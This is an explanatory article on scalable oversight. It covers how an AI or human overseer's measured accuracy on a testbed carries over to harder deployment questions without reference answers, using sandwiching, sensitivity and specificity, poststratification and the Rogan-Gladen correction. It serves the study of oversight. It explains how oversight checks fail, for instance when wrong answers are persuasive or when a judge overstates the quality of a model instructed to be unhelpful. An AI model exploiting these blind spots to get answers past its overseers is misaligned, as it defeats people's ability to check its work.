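# Carrying measured overseer accuracy over to harder questions without reference answers

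## How overseer accuracy is measured and what it is used to predict

People now rely on AI models for answers that they cannot easily check. The overseer decides whether each answer is correct, and can be a person working alone, a person with an AI assistant, or a second AI model acting as judge. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the problem of supervising models reliably, in a way that stays effective after they reach broadly human-level performance.

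Checking an answer usually draws on the same knowledge as producing it. Someone who never studied chemistry mostly judges whether a chemistry answer sounds right, and an overseer who knows less than the model is in a similar position. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led a team at OpenAI working on this problem, wrote in 2023 that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" (quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*). Using experts as overseers only partly solves this. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that human experts specialise ever more narrowly as tasks get harder, and that on some tasks nobody can produce the right answer to check against.

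Overseers' verdicts have two main uses. Much of the research uses them as training signals, so that a model learns to give the kind of answers the overseer approves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that once a model is deployed, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Both uses require knowing how often the overseer is right.

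To measure an overseer's accuracy, researchers assemble a testbed, a set of questions with reference answers that they treat as true. The overseer judges a model's answers without seeing the reference answers, and the researchers count the overseer's mistakes. The resulting figure describes accuracy on the testbed, but its readers mostly want to predict accuracy on deployment questions, the real questions for which they will depend on the overseer. Many of those questions have no reference answer.

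### Sandwiching

The best-known way to run such a test is sandwiching, so called because the model's ability on some task lies between that of two groups of people. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the idea to a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell.

Bowman and colleagues describe three parties: experts, a model, and non-experts. The experts have all the skills the task requires and try in good faith to judge it well, so their verdicts serve as the reference. The model has most of the relevant knowledge, but its users cannot count on it to apply that knowledge as they want. The non-experts understand the task and want it done properly, but lack some skill or knowledge they would need to do it themselves or to check the model's attempts. They must still get reliable work out of the model and have justified confidence that the work is reliable.

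Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also a great deal of debunked research and uninformed posting. The question is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical textbook. They might, for example, ask the same question in many ways and keep only the advice that comes back consistently and with sensible reasons. When they are satisfied, clinicians score the result.

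A full research programme repeats this in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying until they believe the model performs well, and the experts then judge whether it does. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. They want a technique that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without expert feedback, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. The design therefore includes a claim about questions outside the experiment.

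Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways to make a first experiment feasible. Their participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, which makes the experiment similar to the ordinary case of a person deciding whether to believe a chatbot. They also dropped the experts and scored participants against the answer key of an existing multiple-choice test. This is far cheaper, but without experts nobody can measure how well the model would have done under the best available supervision. The version with experts remains in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a non-expert steering a model as it drafts a document and an expert evaluating the outcome. It measures success by the gap between non-expert and expert supervision.

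Measuring an overseer's accuracy requires experts or an answer key to tell right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise the experimenter can record that the overseer accepted an answer, but not whether accepting it was a mistake. A full answer key isn't always necessary. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes having specialists mark the options that are definitely wrong in their own field, and estimating a model's accuracy from those partial labels. This makes more questions usable, but it still depends on people who know part of the answer for certain.

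The questions in a sandwiching experiment are hard for the overseer but not for everyone. Often the experimenter creates the difficulty. In one of their two tasks, Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which an educated adult could answer after reading the whole story. Limiting reading time is a reasonable way to make a weak overseer, but a hurried reader may not make the same kinds of errors as an unhurried scientist facing an unsolved problem. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which strategies worked, and note that this has no analogue for questions about which people are truly uncertain.

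### Four counts and five measures

Suppose a model answers 100 testbed questions and gets 70 of them right. An overseer then accepts or rejects each answer. Every answer falls into one of four cells:

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Answer is wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of answers that are correct before any overseeing, here 70 out of 100, or 0.7. It depends on the model and the questions, not on the overseer. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts, here 63 out of 70, or 0.9. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejects, here 18 out of 30, or 0.6. This overseer is good at recognising correct answers but rather poor at catching errors.

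Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which here is 63 out of 75, or 84%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, which is (63 + 18) out of 100, or 81%. Much of this vocabulary comes from medical testing, where the base rate is called prevalence and precision is called positive predictive value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity and specificity in the same way for an AI judge that marks answers correct or incorrect.

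A short derivation ties these measures together. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, work through it for software that predicts the biological activity of chemicals, and nothing in it depends on chemistry. Out of N answers, base rate × N are correct, and the overseer accepts a fraction of them equal to the sensitivity. The other (1 − base rate) × N are wrong, and the overseer rejects a fraction of those equal to the specificity. Adding the two kinds of right verdict and dividing by N gives

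accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate).

For the table above this is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.81, as it should be.

Suppose the same overseer judges answers to 100 harder questions, of which the model gets only 30 right, and that for now its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The overseer accepts 27 of the 30 correct answers and 28 of the 70 wrong ones. Its accuracy drops from 81% to 69%. Its precision drops from 84% to 49%, so an accepted answer is now slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

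| | Base rate 0.7 | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Precision | 84% | 69% | 49% |
| Share of answers accepted | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| Share of rejected answers that are wrong | 72% | 86% | 93% |

The overseer doesn't change from one column to the next, but the model makes more mistakes. The overseer accepts the same fraction of them, so more wrong answers get through. Its rejections become more likely to be correct, but that does little to help someone who needs an answer to act on.

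Accuracy can rise as the base rate falls. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* rearranges the accuracy formula as specificity + (sensitivity − specificity) × base rate, so the direction of the change depends on which of the two is larger. For a stricter overseer with the numbers reversed, sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.9, accuracy rises from 69% to 81% as the base rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3, while precision falls from 93% to 72%. Anyone looking only at accuracy would conclude that oversight works better on the harder questions. Similarly, in a synthetic example from Guesné and colleagues, a classifier has lower sensitivity and specificity on a second test set but higher accuracy, because the two sets have different base rates.

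Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. An overseer who accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and scores 70% on the first set of questions without checking anything. Experimenters also often choose the base rate themselves. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites consultancy experiments that assign the model the wrong answer half the time. That fixes the base rate at 0.5, where accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. This is a sensible convention for comparing judges, but the error rate of a deployed model isn't fixed at half in this way.

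### The transport question

Using accuracy measured on one set of questions to estimate accuracy on another is what statisticians call transport. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) repeats an old warning that a prediction model's performance in one population may not reflect its performance in another when the two differ in composition. For overseers, the question is whether accuracy measured on a testbed, perhaps after some adjustment, holds for deployment questions that are harder and have no reference answers.

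The precision predicted for harder questions depends partly on which measure is carried over. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, compare two practices from medicine. One assumes that precision stays the same in the new population. The other assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same and recomputes precision from the new base rate. For the overseer in the table, the first predicts a precision of 84% on the harder questions and the second predicts 49%, from the same data. Neither practice is reliable. In a numerical example from the paper, the true precision in the new population is 40%, while carrying precision over gives 30% and carrying sensitivity and specificity over gives 43%. They argue that none of these measures is a fixed property of the test, because all of them depend on how the causes of the outcome are distributed in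 the population.

Carrying over sensitivity and specificity is nonetheless tempting, because it buys so much. Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's verdicts depend only on whether the answer is correct, and in the same way on both sets of questions. Then the share of answers that the judge accepts, which anyone can count without a reference answer, is enough to recover the base rate:

base rate = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

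With 55% accepted, this gives (0.55 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.3, which is correct, and precision can be calculated from that. Lee and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that evaluators use the same judge and instructions on both sets, but this doesn't ensure that the new answers are equally easy to judge.

The spectrum effect is the variation in a test's sensitivity or specificity across different kinds of cases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that the effect arises because tests err most often on cases close to the dividing line, and some groups contain more of those cases than others.

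A small change in specificity can cause large errors in these predictions. Suppose errors are harder to spot on the harder questions, so specificity falls to 0.4, while sensitivity stays at 0.9 and the base rate of correct answers is 0.3. The overseer then accepts 69% of the answers. A researcher who still believes specificity is 0.6 puts 0.69 into the formula, concludes that the model is right 58% of the time, and expects 76% of the accepted answers to be correct. In fact, only 39% are. Nothing visible at deployment would reveal the mistake, since a good model would also produce a high acceptance rate.

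How much can go wrong depends on how the deployment questions differ from those in the testbed, and there are three cases. In the mildest, deployment has the same kinds of question in different proportions. For example, the testbed might be mostly easy questions with some hard ones, while deployment is mostly hard questions with some easy ones. Overall sensitivity and specificity will shift even if the overseer performs exactly as before on each kind. The testbed still provides some evidence about every kind of question that matters, provided that someone can tell which kind a new question belongs to.

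Deployment may also bring kinds of question that no testbed contained, such as questions that no expert can answer and that therefore could not have had reference answers. Research also contains many less clear-cut examples. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses research tasks that are hard to supervise and have no clear test of success, and argues that better judges and interfaces are unlikely to be enough for them because human judgement is itself limited. For questions like these, there is no measured sensitivity or specificity to reweight, so any figure has to rest on an assumption about how performance continues beyond the tested range.

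Finally, an overseer's accuracy can change even when the questions stay the same, because a different model makes different mistakes, some of them much harder to notice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler scores a judge by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The same AI judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. A testbed score therefore applies to a particular pair of overseer and model. Fiedler advises checking the judge against labelled answers from each new model before reusing an old score, but those labels aren't available for deployment questions without reference answers.

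## Statistical theory of reweighting accuracy by difficulty

In the mildest transport problem, only the mix of questions changes. Pollsters face the same problem when their sample contains too many older voters. They estimate support separately in each age group, then average the groups using the electorate's age shares instead of the sample's, a method called poststratification. For an overseer, the groups are strata of questions of similar difficulty, and the share of correct verdicts replaces support for a candidate.

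### Poststratification

Suppose researchers sort 200 testbed questions into three strata by difficulty, score an overseer on them, and sort a large sample of deployment questions by the same rule. Sorting questions without reference answers is itself hard, so assume for now that the rule works.

| Stratum | Testbed items | Testbed share | Deployment share | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
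| Easy | 100 | 50% | 10% | 92% |
| Medium | 70 | 35% | 30% | 78% |
| Hard | 30 | 15% | 60% | 60% |

The headline accuracy is 0.50 × 92 + 0.35 × 78 + 0.15 × 60 = 82.3%. Weighting by the deployment shares instead gives 0.10 × 92 + 0.30 × 78 + 0.60 × 60 = 68.6%. The overseer's accuracy within each stratum is the same in both calculations, so the 13.7-point drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of questions.

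The calculation starts from an identity that always holds:

accuracy at deployment = sum over strata of (deployment share × accuracy at deployment within the stratum).

Researchers can find the share of deployment questions in each difficulty stratum by sorting the questions and counting them. They can't measure the overseer's accuracy on those questions without reference answers, so they use its testbed accuracy in the same stratum instead. The result is wrong if the two accuracies differ.

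Reweighting can change which overseer looks best. A second overseer with accuracies of 85%, 77% and 70% scores 80.0% on the testbed, a little below the first. On the deployment mix it scores 73.6%, five points above the first. Jon Steingrimsson, Constantine Gatsonis and Issa Dahabreh warn of this problem for prediction models in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*. Analysts often choose between models by cross-validation, which means fitting each model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. If the data come from a different population than the one the analysts care about, they are likely to choose a worse model for that population.

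### Weighting each item by its odds

An equivalent method averages the verdicts over the whole testbed, weighting each item by its stratum's deployment share divided by the stratum's testbed share. Easy items get a weight of 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, medium items 0.86 and hard items 4, so one hard item counts as much as twenty easy ones. The weighted average is again 68.6%, because multiplying each stratum's testbed share by its weight gives its deployment share.

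The weights above are proportional to the odds that a question of each difficulty came from deployment when the 200 testbed items are pooled with 1,000 deployment questions. The pool has 100 easy questions from each source, so the odds for an easy question are 1 to 1. They are 300 to 70, or about 4.3, for a medium question and 600 to 30, or 20, for a hard one. Steingrimsson and colleagues' estimator weights each testbed item's score by these odds, adds up the results and divides by the number of deployment questions, which gives (92 + 234 + 360) / 1,000 = 0.686. Collecting 10,000 deployment questions instead would multiply both the odds and the divisor by ten, so the size of that sample affects only the estimate's precision.

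With three strata, a table works as well as odds. Odds become useful when researchers record many features, such as subject, answer length and a continuous difficulty score, because most combinations of features then occur once or never. A regression can still estimate the probability that a question with given features came from deployment, which can be converted to odds.

Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, compare this with two alternatives. The first predicts the error from the features and averages the predictions over the deployment sample. The second, the doubly robust estimator, adds to that average the odds-weighted mean of actual minus predicted error on the testbed. Suppose a regression predicts accuracies of 90%, 78% and 66% for the three strata above. Averaged over the deployment mix,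 they give 72.0%. On the testbed, the regression is 2 points too low for easy items and 6 points too high for hard ones, so the correction, using the deployment weights, is −3.4 points. The corrected estimate is 68.6%. The odds are correct in this example, so they make up for the poor regression. The doubly robust estimator converges on the true value if either the odds or the regression is correct.

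### The two conditions

Both methods require the overseer to be equally accurate in the testbed and in deployment within each stratum. They also require overlap, meaning that every kind of deployment question also occurs in the testbed.

Steingrimsson and colleagues consider a model whose predictions depend only on recorded features. Their version of the equal-accuracy condition is that, given those features, the outcome has the same distribution in both populations. They prove that, under this condition and overlap, the model's average error in the new population equals both the stratum average and the odds-weighted average. The proof is about measuring the model's error, so it holds even if the model is badly wrong.

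Reweighting an overseer's accuracy requires a stronger version of the condition, because the overseer's verdict depends on the full text of the answer and not only on the question's difficulty. Within each difficulty stratum, the joint distribution of correctness and verdict must be the same in the testbed and in deployment. Even if the questions in both are equally hard and the model gets them right equally often, the overseer's accuracy could differ because the wrong answers in one are much more persuasive.

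The paper also warns that a model's measured error may not carry over from one population to another, even when both have the same average outcome for every combination of features. If the model is correctly specified, its predictions can still carry over. For example, a model that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 1 when outcomes are +1 or −1 with equal chance, and 9 when they are +3 or −3 with equal chance, although the average outcome is 0 in both cases.

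Researchers can at least check whether the size of the error varies with each recorded feature. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a feature for which it does a prediction error modifier. If such a feature is distributed differently in the two populations, the unadjusted figure is likely to be misleading. In one of their illustrations, both the error and the odds of belonging to the new population rise with the same feature, so the unadjusted figure understates the error in the new population. Difficulty has the same effect in the example above. An unrecorded feature can also make the figure misleading, and no weighting of the recorded features is guaranteed to correct it.

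A stratum of "hard" questions might include both an algebra problem and a question about case law, and the overseer may be good at only one of them. Splitting hard questions by subject, length and style makes equal accuracy within each stratum more plausible, but it reduces overlap because more strata have no testbed items.

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used poststratification by difficulty in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*. They had a language model rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 invented personas, and discarded rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. The remaining questions differed between personas, so a persona might have looked easy to understand only because its hard questions had been discarded. To prevent this, they grouped the original questions into ten clusters by how well the tested models did on them, and weighted the clusters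 so that every persona had the same mix.

The method suits this setting well because every question came from a benchmark with known answers, so anyone could compute its difficulty. That isn't possible for a deployment question without a reference answer. The results also show why recording difficulty alone may not be enough. Rewording a question while preserving its content changed the models' performance considerably, and some styles led to poor performance with every model tested. The changes were in how often models answer correctly, not in how well overseers judge them, but a testbed of formally worded questions could differ from deployment in both respects.

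### Sampling error and sparse strata

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The variance of a stratified average is the sum over strata of

share² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of items.

This gives the headline figure a standard error of about 2.6 points with the testbed shares and 5.6 points with the deployment shares. With the deployment shares, the 95% interval around 68.6% runs from about 58% to 80%, and the 30 hard items carry 60% of the weight and account for 93% of the variance. By a common rule of thumb, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 200 weighted items are equivalent to about 75 unweighted ones.

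The obvious remedy is to use more hard items. If the researchers had drawn the 200 items in deployment proportions, the standard error would have been 3.2 points. Getting it back to 2.6 points with the existing easy and medium items would take about 200 hard items instead of 30. But hard questions with trustworthy reference answers are usually the most expensive to obtain.

Reweighted estimates can also be unreliable when the effective sample is large. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) estimated several models' scores by reweighting responses that a different model had written. The raw weights were so uneven that for most of the models the effective sample was below 1% of the actual one. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the estimates ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance. The probabilities used to compute the weights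 were unreliable, and smoothing could not make up for the fact that the original model had rarely written the kind of response typical of the others. Whole responses are a much finer classification than three difficulty levels, but similar problems can arise as the number of strata grows.

Suppose the researchers split each of the three difficulty levels by six subjects. This gives 18 strata, with about five items in each hard one. An accuracy computed from five items can only be a multiple of 20%, and its value depends largely on chance. Multilevel regression with poststratification is a standard remedy for sparse strata. Political scientists use it to estimate opinion in small states from national polls.

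The regression predicts accuracy from difficulty and subject, and it treats the remaining differences between strata as draws from a common distribution whose spread it estimates from all the data. Each stratum's estimate becomes a compromise between its own items and the prediction. In a simplified form,

estimate = w × own accuracy + (1 − w) × predicted accuracy,

where w = spread² / (spread² + sampling variance). Say the regression predicts 60% for hard chemistry questions, strata typically differ from their predictions by 10 points, and the overseer got one chemistry item out of five right. Then w is 0.17 and the estimate is 53%, not 20%. With ten right out of fifty, w would be 0.68 and the estimate 33%. The researchers put these estimates into the poststratification formula in place of the raw accuracies.

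Pooling can also introduce bias, and for oversight the bias may be dangerous because it overstates accuracy on hard questions. Suppose the regression has no term for difficulty and pulls the hard stratum's estimate towards the overall accuracy of 82.3%. With the same 10-point spread and 30 hard items, the hard estimate rises from 60% to 70%, and the deployment figure from 68.6% to about 75%. The standard error also shrinks, so the worse estimate looks more certain. A regression that continues the fall from easy to medium predicts 64% for hard questions, which gives a hard estimate of 62% and a deployment figure of about 70%. When the hard stratum is thin, much of its estimate comes from easier questions and an assumed trend, and researchers should report this.

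Pooling neighbouring difficulty levels is a milder version of the same idea. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's accuracy at each level when only some items have trusted labels. Labelled items at that level count fully, and those at nearby levels count less the further away they are. The estimator also uses signals that are easy to collect for every item, such as judge scores and the model's stated confidence. These signals need not be accurate, because they serve only to reduce noise. Across eight benchmarks of 500 items each, with 50 to 200 labelled, the estimator's mean squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than that of an estimate from the labels alone. The researchers measured error against an accuracy profile smoothed in the same way, so the comparison leaves out any bias from the smoothing.

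### Reweighting sensitivity and specificity separately

An overseer's accuracy within a stratum depends partly on how often the model answers correctly in that stratum. The following values are consistent with the accuracies in the earlier example.

| Stratum | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 65% | 92% |
| Medium | 70% | 90% | 50% | 78% |
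| Hard | 40% | 90% | 40% | 60% |

If the deployed model now gets only 20% of the hard questions right, and the overseer's sensitivity and specificity don't change, the overseer's accuracy on hard questions drops from 60% to 50%. Its true accuracy on the deployment mix is then 62.6%, but reweighting the old accuracies still gives 68.6%. Precision falls more, from 65% to 53%. Reweighting accuracy therefore assumes that the base rate within every stratum is the same in deployment as in the testbed. This is a strong assumption, because researchers often set the testbed's base rate themselves.

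Treating sensitivity and specificity separately removes that assumption. Sensitivity concerns only correct answers, so each stratum is weighted by its share of the correct answers at deployment; for specificity, the weights are shares of the wrong answers. With the base rates in the table, hard questions account for 44% of the correct answers at deployment but 78% of the wrong ones. Reweighted sensitivity is 91%, barely below the testbed's 93%, while specificity falls from 49% to 43%.

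This again reduces precision. Of the 30 hard testbed answers, 12 are correct and 18 are wrong, so the specificity on hard answers, which matters most, is estimated from 18 verdicts and has a standard error of about 12 points. The weights are also harder to obtain because they require the deployed model's base rate in each stratum. No one has checked that model's answers, so the researchers have to infer the base rates from the overseer's own verdicts.

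### The Rogan-Gladen correction under distribution shift

Researchers usually infer the base rate from the share of accepted answers, using the same formula as Lee and colleagues. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, where it estimates how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues report that the corrected estimate stays unbiased under distribution shift, while estimates from rival methods do not.

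The main alternative is prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average overcount on a labelled calibration set from the share of answers the judge accepts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen when the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under study. But the average overcount shifts when the base rate does. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the share of correct answers was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Rogan-Gladen estimates stayed close to the true 50% throughout, while the alternatives were biased whenever the two shares differed.

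That simulation kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity identical in both sets, so "distribution shift" here means only a change in the proportion of correct answers. To see how much the assumption of constant error rates matters, suppose researchers calibrate a judge on answers that are 70% correct and find a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. At deployment, only 30% of the answers are correct. In the first column below, the judge's error rates stay the same. In the second, specificity falls to 0.4, as in the earlier example of errors that are harder to spot.

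| Estimated base rate (truth: 30%) | Specificity stays at 0.7 | Specificity falls to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted, uncorrected | 48% | 69% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 46% | 67% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 30% | 65% |

In the second column, the formula gives (0.69 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 65%. The correction removes 4 points of a 39-point error. The confidence interval does not reflect the remaining error because it covers only sampling error. With 1,000 deployment answers and 200 calibration answers, 140 of them correct, the interval would run from roughly 55% to 75%.

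Fiedler derives the size of this bias for borrowed error rates:

bias = [base rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − base rate) × change in specificity] / (borrowed sensitivity + borrowed specificity − 1).

In the example this is 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.6, or 35 points. Weak judges are especially risky because the denominator shrinks as a judge gets closer to guessing, so the same change in error rates has a larger effect.

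The effect is just as large with real answers. In Fiedler's biology example, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.99 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.75 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%, and the judge accepted 69.9% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on Qwen lowered it to 24.4%. Gemma was about 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

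Both models answered questions from the same set, which Fiedler split at random into calibration and test questions. Sorting the questions by difficulty therefore probably would not have helped much, because the problem came from which model wrote the answers.

Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the claim about distribution shift, but they too changed only the class balance and did not test what happens when new cases are harder for the judge. They used 9,999 pairs of chatbot responses with recorded human preferences. In the calibration set they varied how often the first response won, from 30% to 70%, and they left the test set at its natural 51%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was off by less than 0.007 on average. Their own method, which calibrates the judge's continuous score, was off by 0.14 in one direction or the other at the extremes. When the calibration and test sets matched, their method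 was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032 for Rogan-Gladen.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that response length, style or type of prompt might affect the judge differently in the two sets, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. They suggest measuring the judge's error rates separately in groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and combining the results.

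### How 2026 estimators handle deployment weights

That suggestion amounts to poststratifying the Rogan-Gladen correction, and difficulty can define the groups. If specificity fell to 0.4 only because the deployment questions were all hard, and the judge also has a specificity of 0.4 on hard calibration questions, the formula becomes (0.69 + 0.4 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.4 − 1) and returns the true 30%. However, with only the 12 correct and 18 wrong answers to hard questions from the earlier testbed, the standard error would be about 28 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 would require more than 500 reliably labeled wrong answers to hard questions.

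The analysis by Chen and colleagues has no deployment weights, because it treats the labelled items as a random subset of a single population. Zhang and colleagues weight each testbed item by the ratio of its difficulty level's share in deployment to that level's share in the testbed, then use the easily collected signals to reduce the variance. Their theorem assumes that the ratios are known and bounded, and that labels and signals behave the same way within each level in both settings. These are the poststratification conditions plus the requirement that the deployment mix is known exactly. They prove the result but run no experiment on it. Their score measures the model's accuracy. To measure an overseer's, one would replace "the answer is correct" with "the verdict is correct" as the outcome.

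Landesberg and Narayan test the equal-accuracy assumption. For each new model or setting, they recommend collecting about 50 to 200 trusted labels and checking whether the calibrated judge is right on average. In their main experiment, a small AI judge scored responses to 4,961 prompts, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted scores. Calibration from the base model carried over to a rerun of the same model, a larger model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a model they had instructed to be unhelpful, whose quality the judge overstated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the check fails, they advise recalibrating or not reporting an absolute figure. Even when it passes, the judge can be wrong about subgroups whose errors cancel in the average.

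When trusted labels for deployment answers are available, estimating the result directly from them may be better than using them to correct a judge. Lee and colleagues compared seven AI judges on human preference data from Chatbot Arena and found that, for all seven, direct estimation from the human labels would have been more precise than using the labels to calibrate the judge. Neither option exists for questions without reference answers, so researchers have to assume that the judge errs on those questions as often as it did on the testbed.

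## Measuring difficulty when the answer is unknown

Poststratification by difficulty requires labeling the difficulty of every deployment question without knowing its answer. The obvious measure, the share of people or models that get a question right, works only on the testbed, where the answers are known. The substitutes are ratings by experts or users, the time people take, difficulty predicted from the question's text, and disagreement among models.

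### Difficulty from scored answers

A question's pass rate is the share of a pool of models that answer it correctly, so it depends on which models are in the pool. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, allows for this by estimating an ability for each test taker and a difficulty for each question together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

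In the Rasch model, a test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time. The probability of success is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 12% when it is two units below. A question that models of ability 2 solve half the time therefore has difficulty 2, while one that models of ability −1 solve half the time has difficulty −1, even though both pass rates are 50%. When every model attempts every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the pass rate does, so it helps most when different models have attempted different questions.

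Sharpnack and Lo (2026), in *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, use a version that allows for guessing:

probability = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty)),

where g is the chance of guessing correctly and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers. With four options and a = 1, someone two units below the difficulty now succeeds 34% of the time.

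Suppose five models with abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 attempt a new question and two of them get it right. Under the Rasch model, the best-fitting difficulty is the one at which the expected number of correct answers is two. That difficulty is about 0.6, which gives the models 7%, 17%, 35%, 60% and 80% chances of answering correctly. Five responses give only a rough estimate, and Sharpnack and Lo note that high-stakes tests often need hundreds of responses per question.

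If a question has no reference answer, the five models still respond, but nobody can mark their responses. Every difficulty then fits the data equally well, so the estimate is whatever the researchers assumed beforehand or predicted from the question's content. Even with a reference answer, if every model gets a question wrong, the results show that it is hard for these models but put no upper limit on its difficulty.

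A pass rate of zero can also come from too few attempts. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) found that for 0.8% to 9.6% of questions, depending on the setup, a model failed all six randomly sampled attempts but succeeded in at least one run without random sampling.

### Ratings, time and text

Timing an expert is one way to measure a question's difficulty, but if the expert gives up, the time is only a lower bound on how long the question takes to solve. An expert who quickly reaches a wrong answer makes the question look easy.

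Researchers can test difficulty ratings on examination questions, whose difficulty they know from candidates' results. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 12 AI models rate the difficulty of 201 questions from the US medical licensing examination and 158 from the examination for physician assistants. They compared the ratings with measured difficulty by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.44 on the first examination and from 0.02 to 0.49 on the second, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest on both.

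The models also used only part of the scale. They gave each question a difficulty percentile, so about a fifth of the ratings should have been above 80, but GPT-5.6 Sol never went above 68 on the first examination or 58 on the second. A researcher who used its ratings and defined "hard" as above 80 would have found no hard questions. Xiong and colleagues then gave the models a guide to difficulty that Claude Opus 5 had written after studying questions of known difficulty. The models then used more of the scale, but the rank correlations of all five commercial models fell on both examinations.

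Results were more lopsided for programming problems. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) asked the 2024 model GPT-4o to label 1,825 problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. It matched the site's label 37.75% of the time and called 83% of the 385 hard problems easy. A conventional classifier reached 86%, but it received numerical data that had been removed from GPT-4o's prompts, such as input limits and the share of submitted solutions that passed. The share of passing solutions comes from scored attempts, which a question without a reference answer doesn't have.

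Human experts are not necessarily better at estimating difficulty. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, asked three professors to estimate how many students would answer true/false questions on machine learning correctly. The professors had limited ability to tell easy questions from difficult ones, and asking Gemini 2.5 directly worked better. A predictor based on how uncertain AI models were when answering the questions did better still, after training on only 42 questions with known student results.

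Such a predictor needs no answer to the new question, and neither does one that uses only the question's text, like the one in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025). How well text predicts difficulty depends on the subject. Xiong and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.87 for primary-school maths and reading questions, but only 0.32 for a predictor tested on 12,038 medical licensing questions. All of these predictors learn from questions that somebody could score, so applying them to questions beyond anyone's ability assumes that the same features make those questions hard.

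### Disagreement among models

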